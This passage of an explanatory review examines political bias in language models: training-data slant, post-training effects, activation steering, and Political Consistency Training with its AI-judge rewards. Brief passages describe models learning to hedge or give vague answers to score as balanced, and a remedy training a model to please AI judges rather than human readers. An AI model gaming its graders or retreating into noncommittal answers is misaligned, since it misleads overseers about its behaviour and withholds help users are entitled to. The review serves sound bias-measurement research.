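Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and R² is the share of the variation in final opinions that participants' earlier answers explain. The precision of Velez and colleagues' results implies an R² of about 0.8. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would then take about 1,250 people per group. If a fifth of participants dropped out before the last survey, the study would need to recruit about 12,500 people across the eight groups.

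The researchers would also score all 100 answers with existing automated methods, such as IssueBench's stance labels and OpenAI's five axes, and check which scores best predict the changes in readers' opinions. They could then use the best score to forecast the effect of current models' unedited answers and test the forecast on new readers. If readers changed their opinions only after reading answers more slanted than any that current models give by default, the default lean would still matter for fairness, but there would be little reason to expect a single default answer to change many votes.

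## Experiments that change the model: where bias comes from and what reduces it

Tests of finished models can show that a model leans left, but not why. To find a cause, researchers have to change something about the model, such as its training text, and check whether the lean changes too. The same kind of experiment can show whether a remedy works.

### The text a model learns from

The most direct way to test the effect of training text is to train copies of one model on different text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues gave older models further training on left- or right-leaning news and social media posts. The slant of the text predicted how the models behaved on contested topics, according to the summary in Bladon and Bent's *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026). The experiments by Waight and colleagues with state media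 also changed the training text, and they support the same conclusion.

Training text can therefore cause a lean. It's harder to show that training text caused the lean of today's chatbots, because most developers keep their data secret. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three model families with public data: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled at least 145,000 documents from each dataset and had two AI models sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral.

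| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main training text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Falcon 2, main training text | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, main training text | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, example answers used in post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, preferred and rejected answers used in post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

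These counts are rough. On a test set of news articles, the AI classifier missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. It also labelled 14% of neutral articles as partisan. More than nine in ten training documents are neutral, so even a much lower error rate would add many neutral documents to the table's partisan counts. But a separate count based on the known leaning of news outlets also showed an imbalance in the same direction in the main training text.

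Ceron and colleagues also measured which side the documents and the models took on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The two sets of positions had an average correlation of 0.88. This doesn't establish that each model copied its own training text, because the positions in the different main training texts correlate with each other at 0.96. Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's training text about as well as Falcon's own. The result is consistent with models picking up a slant common to most English web text. Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim, and the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed the text.

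### What post-training adds

Ceron and colleagues conclude that OLMo's political positions were largely in place before post-training, because the correlation between the positions in the text and the model's positions rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 afterwards. But a correlation doesn't measure how strong the positions are, so it wouldn't change if post-training doubled the strength of every position. The models did take weaker positions before post-training, partly because they were bad at following the instructions.

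Bladon and Bent reach nearly the opposite conclusion about bias towards countries. They tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. They gave the models descriptions of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the order of the countries and asked which had acted *less* justifiably, so that a tendency to pick the first answer would cancel out.

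Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China before post-training, but favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. The pattern across developers is much less certain. Six of the seven models moved in the direction their developer's home country would suggest, which was towards China for Chinese developers and away from it for American and French ones. However, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

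Bladon and Bent acknowledge that multiple-choice questions might miss a lean that a model has before post-training. This could reconcile the two studies. Before post-training, a model will probably favour a carbon tax when continuing a Green party leaflet and oppose one when continuing an oil company's press release, so its average answer reveals little. Post-training makes it usually answer as one consistent speaker. The training text would then determine which opinions the model can express and how common each is, and post-training would determine which ones the assistant usually expresses.

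Other results fit this account. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, a survey study by Santurkar and colleagues found that models leaned conservative before post-training and moved left after it. Santurkar and colleagues suspected that the shift came from the workers who create the post-training data, who tend to be young, well educated and liberal. But post-training doesn't push every model the same way. *Whose Norms?* (2026), a study of social norms, found that post-training made Llama more likely to put personal preferences above cultural expectations, and made DeepSeek and Mistral less likely to do so.

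### Changing a model's politics in English

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, deliberately changed the political leanings of two small models, Phi 3.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They took 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos, half left-wing and half right-wing, and trained one copy of each model to give left-wing responses to them and another to give right-wing responses.

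Their method, direct preference optimisation, shows the model a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. When training starts, p equals q for both answers, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the model doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

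The English training moved answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian almost as much as in English, so a remedy trained in one Western language may work in others, although a harmful change would spread just as easily. The right-wing training had the larger effect on multiple-choice answers because the models had started on the left. But when Weeber and colleagues asked for opinionated summaries, almost all the models still leaned left, including those with right-wing training, though these leaned less, so a researcher who used only the multiple-choice answers would have overestimated the change.

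### Larger models

In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave older open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting guide, in German and English. They converted each model's agreement with five parties into seats in an imaginary parliament and calculated how far left of centre the average seat was. On a scale where 100% means the leftmost party holds every seat, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 9%, those with 32 billion scored 14%, and the largest scored 22%.

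This scale has an odd centre because Exler and colleagues followed the parliament's seating plan, which puts the Greens in the middle of the five parties. A model that moved from the Social Democrats to the Greens would therefore appear to move right.

Small models may also score near the centre because their answers are closer to random. Random answers agree about equally with every party, which gives a score near 0%. Debevc and colleagues expected this problem on the Political Compass Test and found it in their smallest model. Larger models are also often trained on different data, so comparing products can't isolate the effect of size.

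Larger models seem to be about as susceptible to politically biased prompts as smaller ones. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and found that a politically biased prompt reduced the quality of their summaries by similar amounts.

### What open models could now show

OLMo 3 makes a much better experiment possible, because its developer has published the post-training data and intermediate versions of the model. Researchers could start from the version before post-training and repeat the rest of the process with four sets of example answers:

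| Example answers | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The original set | The usual lean |
| Left-leaning answers removed until the two sides are equal | Whether the imbalance matters |
| All partisan answers removed | Whether the lean comes from elsewhere |
| The same number of answers removed at random | Whether removing any data has the same effect |

Only about 2.6% of the example answers are partisan, so the sets with and without them would be nearly the same size. Researchers would need to filter the later preference data in the same way, or it could restore the left lean. If a model still leaned left without any partisan examples, the cause would be either the main training text or examples that seem non-political, such as answers that teach a cautious or inclusive tone.

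Repeating a model's main training would take a great deal of computing. But OLmo's developer used the last tenth of the computing for that stage to train on a smaller, filtered dataset, and researchers could repeat only that part with different political content. To study the effect of model size, they could use the Pythia models, which come in many sizes trained on the same text. Giving every size the same post-training would separate the effect of size from that of the data.

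### Activation steering, step by step

Activation steering changes a model's answers without retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its parts produces a list of numbers, called activations. If these numbers differ consistently between liberal and conservative text, a researcher can shift them toward either pattern as the model writes.

Gurgurov and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They fed it 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and recorded the output of every attention head, a component that combines information from different words. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart from that head's output alone. The best classifier was right 90% of the time. They then selected the 256 heads (a quarter of the total) that best distinguished the two sides.

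For each selected head, they averaged the activations for the liberal texts and for the conservative ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Suppose the activations have only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for liberal texts and (1, 2) for conservative ones. The difference is (4, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. While the model writes, the researcher changes each head's output h as follows:

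h′ = h + α × s × v

Here v is the direction just calculated, s is how much the activations normally vary along it, and α is the strength. If h is (3, 3), s is 1 and α is 2, the new output is (5, 3), which is closer to the liberal average. Reversing the direction gives (1, 3), which is closer to the conservative average.

The method moved Llama's English answers to the Political Compass Test as intended under all 11 wordings of the instruction. Directions calculated from English text also moved the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But in some languages the model often stopped giving usable answers. The table shows the average number of unusable answers to the 62 statements at a strength of 25.

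| Language | No steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

When Llama was steered towards liberal answers in Turkish, more than half of its answers became unusable, so its new position on the political compass means little. A developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem.

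### Less bias, or blander answers?

Gurgurov and colleagues pushed a model towards one side, while Nadeem and colleagues tried to bring models towards neutral in more than 30 languages. Their method first rotates each language's activations to line up with the English ones, so that one steering direction can work for every language. It then steers more strongly when the model's next-word prediction has higher confidence.

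On a scale from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian), the average score moved from −1.10 to −0.37 in English, from −2.49 to −0.78 in Portuguese and from +2.62 to +0.90 in Zulu. Nadeem and colleagues describe this as a substantial reduction in bias with little loss of quality.

The pattern could also mean that the answers became milder. Adding one political direction should push every language the same way, but the Portuguese score rose while the Zulu score fell. In all 32 languages, the new score was between 31% and 44% of the old one. The confidence intervals narrowed by roughly a third to a half, so the answers to individual statements also moved closer together. A model that switched from "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" to milder versions of the same answers would produce this pattern while still agreeing with the same statements. Publishing how many answers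 switched between agreement and disagreement would show which explanation is right.

An earlier study, *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025), reported that steering reduced social bias by up to 50%, with less reduction at higher strengths, but its measures would miss many side effects. It measured bias by counting words such as "equality" and "heritage", so the sentence "capitalism has failed" would count as right-leaning. Its quality score checked length, variety of vocabulary and grammar, so a fluent falsehood could get full marks.

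Steering can also affect behaviour unrelated to its purpose. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening behaviour A could also strengthen B, while strengthening B weakened A. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. The study's forecasting method predicted them much better, and a developer could use it to choose which side effects to test before steering a model's politics.

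### How Political Consistency Training works

Political Consistency Training rewards a model for treating opposing political topics symmetrically. Phan and colleagues designed it to improve both of their consistency scores, one for rhetoric and one for helpfulness. They started with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and used an AI model to select about 500 with a clear left–right divide. From these, they made two sets of about 500 prompts each.

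The helpfulness prompts ask how good or bad something is, such as a policy or politician on one side of an issue. An AI judge grades each answer from 0 (a refusal or extreme hedging) to 5 (direct and thoughtful help). The rewards for grades 0 to 5 are −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2, so even a partly helpful answer with a grade of 3 gets a negative reward.

The sentiment prompts are open, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes two reference texts that appear neutral, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. A second judge compares the model's answer with them and places it on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). Grade 3, midway between the reference texts, earns 4 points, grades 2 and 4 earn 2, and the extremes earn 1. The same judge also grades helpfulness, giving 0 for a broken answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 3 for real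 help. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = balance × helpfulness

The table compares this with simply adding the two numbers.

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Slightly slanted but helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted but helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

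If the judge added the numbers, a balanced but noncommittal answer would score as high as a helpful one with a slight slant, and the model could learn to hedge. With multiplication, the helpful answer scores 6 and the noncommittal one 4, while a useless answer scores zero however balanced it is. Some incentive to hedge remains, because a noncommittal answer still scores higher than a helpful one with a strong slant.

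Phan and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. In each round of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training, and GPT-5.5 in the main test.

### What the training achieved

| | Before | After | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
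| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% |

Grok 4.1 Fast was the best commercial model on both scores. Phan and colleagues also rescored the trained model and six commercial models with other judges. The trained model still outperformed all six, although its Sentiment Consistency fell to 45.2% with DeepSeek as the judge.

A score of 61.5% still leaves plenty of bias. If the judge's grades of frequent, slight and no bias count as 0, 50 and 100%, then between 38.5% and 77% of the pairs showed some bias. The share is 38.5% if every biased pair was graded "frequent" and 77% if every one was graded "slight".

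Phan and colleagues then tried three tests that differ from the training. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, the model's score rose from 82% to 98%, higher than any of the five commercial models they tested, and refusals fell from 4% to 0%. These results are the best evidence that the training transfers, because Anthropic wrote the prompts for its own purposes. But the test still uses matched English requests and an AI judge.

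The second test had the model choose between outcomes for different groups of people, to calculate how many lives in one group it treats as equal to one life in another. Before training, the value it placed on the lives of people with other political orientations typically differed from the value it placed on moderates' lives by a factor of 28. After training, the factor was about 5. For racial groups compared with white people, the factor fell from about 38 to about 3. These gaps shrank even though the training didn't directly target them, but they remained large.

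In the third test, the model chose between pairs of US policy proposals. Its score moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0, but kept a clear left lean. On the same scale, Kamala Harris is at −9.6 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, though these positions are approximate because another AI model simulated the politicians' choices.

### How far to trust the result

Phan and colleagues trained only one fairly small model. Larger models already score higher before this training, so they may gain less from it. The result also depends on AI judges for both training and testing. Using different judges for each prevents the model from exploiting one judge's quirks, but not mistakes that several judges share. A panel of human readers from both parties could check for such mistakes by comparing answers from before and after training.

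The main test also resembles the training. One of its five request templates, "Tell me how good" or "how bad" something is, matches the helpfulness prompts, and subjects such as gun control could occur in both. The shared wording doesn't explain most of the gain, because Sentiment Consistency rose by about 40 points both on that template and on requests to argue a point. The overlap in subjects may explain some of it, and testing only on subjects absent from the training prompts would show whether it does.

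Another problem is that the reference texts define what counts as balanced. If Gemini wrote a mildly left-wing text about a carbon tax and a strongly right-wing one, the midpoint between them would lean right, and the training would reward answers that lean right. Phan and colleagues checked that the two texts in each pair differed clearly, which was true of nearly all of Gemini's pairs but fewer than half of GPT-5.5's. They also checked that neither text slanted the wrong way, but two texts can pass both checks without being equally far from the centre.

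Some of the 50 pairs in the test aren't true counterparts. Besides matching systemic racism with rugged individualism, the test pairs empathy with logic, Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Describing two people accurately may require harsher words about one of them, which the test would penalise. Supporters of both sides could review the pairs and drop those that either side rejects. Phan and colleagues also acknowledge that the topics come from American and Western politics and that the method covers only single answers, so it may miss bias that builds up over a conversation.

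### System prompts and several viewpoints

A system prompt is much cheaper than training. However, in Phan and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's even-handedness instructions raised Sentiment Consistency but lowered Helpfulness Consistency by about the same amount. Many answers went from fully to partly helpful.

When readers ask open questions, they may still prefer answers from a model told to be neutral. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, this instruction reduced the slant that readers perceived and increased their trust. That is compatible with Phan and colleagues' result, because Phan and colleagues' requests mostly asked for one side, while the readers in the other study saw answers to questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty. The same instruction could improve an answer to "Should we have a carbon tax?" but spoil a speech in favour of one.

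Presenting several viewpoints has the same limitation, and doing it more often doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A model can add counter-arguments only when they help one side, or give strong ones for one side and weak ones for the other. In Phan and colleagues' run of Anthropic's test, Qwen3-14B before Political Consistency Training included opposing views unprompted in 39% of answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 27%, but both scored 82% for even-handedness. The training raised Qwen's even-handedness by 16 points, but its rate of including opposing views rose only slightly, to 43%.

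Labels in the training data could make such instructions work better. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which each training prompt includes a label for the editorial perspective of the answer that follows. At deployment, the developer adds the label "UNBIASED", hoping the model will treat it as a stricter version of the labels it has seen. One of the comparison models is trained with shuffled labels. If that model became just as even-handed, the meaning of the labels couldn't explain the improvement.

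### What reducing bias can cost

A method that rewards the midpoint between two sides can reward a false statement. Suppose the left-wing reference text puts the yearly household cost of a carbon tax at $200, the right-wing one puts it at $1,000, and the official estimate is $400. An answer of $600 looks balanced but is wrong. Phan and colleagues write that their method affects only what the two sides dispute. That may usually be true, but partisans also dispute facts, and the reward has no separate term for accuracy. Developers should score factual claims separately and reject any version of the model that gets more of them wrong.

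If training for truthfulness moves models to the left, as the experiment by Fulay and colleagues suggests, a developer who improves a model's accuracy could also increase its measured lean.

Caution makes a model less useful to people who want one-sided writing. If a student preparing for a debate asks for the best case against a carbon tax, an answer that gives half its space to the other side is a poor one. But a model that writes whatever users ask for makes propaganda easier to produce. Political Consistency Training favours helping both sides fully, and it rewards direct answers about how bad a policy, movement or politician is. Some developers will prefer to refuse the harshest requests, which they can do without political bias if they refuse matched requests from both sides equally often.

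Making answers vague is the easiest way to reduce bias and the hardest to detect with a single score. Developers should therefore report the share of one-sided requests the model fulfils alongside any measure of balance.

### A trial that would settle which methods work

Researchers have tested these remedies on different models with different measures, so nobody can say which works best. A fair trial would apply all of them to the same three open models, for example OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3-14B and a larger model from a third developer. Each model would have six versions:

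- the original
- the original with an even-handedness system prompt
- the original with activation steering
- a version trained by direct preference optimisation to prefer balanced answers
- a version with Political Consistency Training
- a control version with the same training prompts but shuffled rewards

The control would show how much of any improvement comes from extra training of any kind. Training results also vary by chance, so the researchers should train each of the last three versions at least three times.

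All the training and steering data would be in English. The tests would be in English, Dutch, Norwegian, Spanish and Turkish, and would be chosen by people who had no part in designing the remedies. One test could use Anthropic's paired requests, translated independently and with local topics added. Another could use the party votes that Chen and colleagues collected in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, with a reversed version of each motion to cancel out any tendency to vote "for". The researchers would also test the model on factual claims that are unwelcome to each side, and have left-wing and right-wing readers rate a sample of the texts without knowing which version of the model produced them.

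Detecting a rise in even-handedness from 82% to 90% takes about 290 pairs of requests for each version. With 300 pairs in each of five languages, the 18 combinations of model and remedy would produce 27,000 pairs of answers, not counting the repeated training runs.

Before starting, the researchers would publish their criteria for success. A reasonable standard would be a clear gain in even-handedness in every language, with no loss of factual accuracy and no fall in the share of one-sided requests that the model fulfils. If a remedy met this standard in English but not in Turkish, it would need training data in more languages. If AI judges rated the model's answers as even-handed but human readers did not, the remedy would have trained the model to score well with the AI judges.

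The researchers would then give every version the same further training on unrelated tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and repeat the tests, because developers update their models this way and an update could undo the remedy. A system prompt is easy to reuse with an updated model, but a steering direction may no longer fit the model's activations, and the effects of training may fade. If Political Consistency Training kept most of its gain and the other methods lost theirs, the extra initial effort it requires would be justified. If its gain also disappeared, developers would have to repeat the training and the tests with every release.
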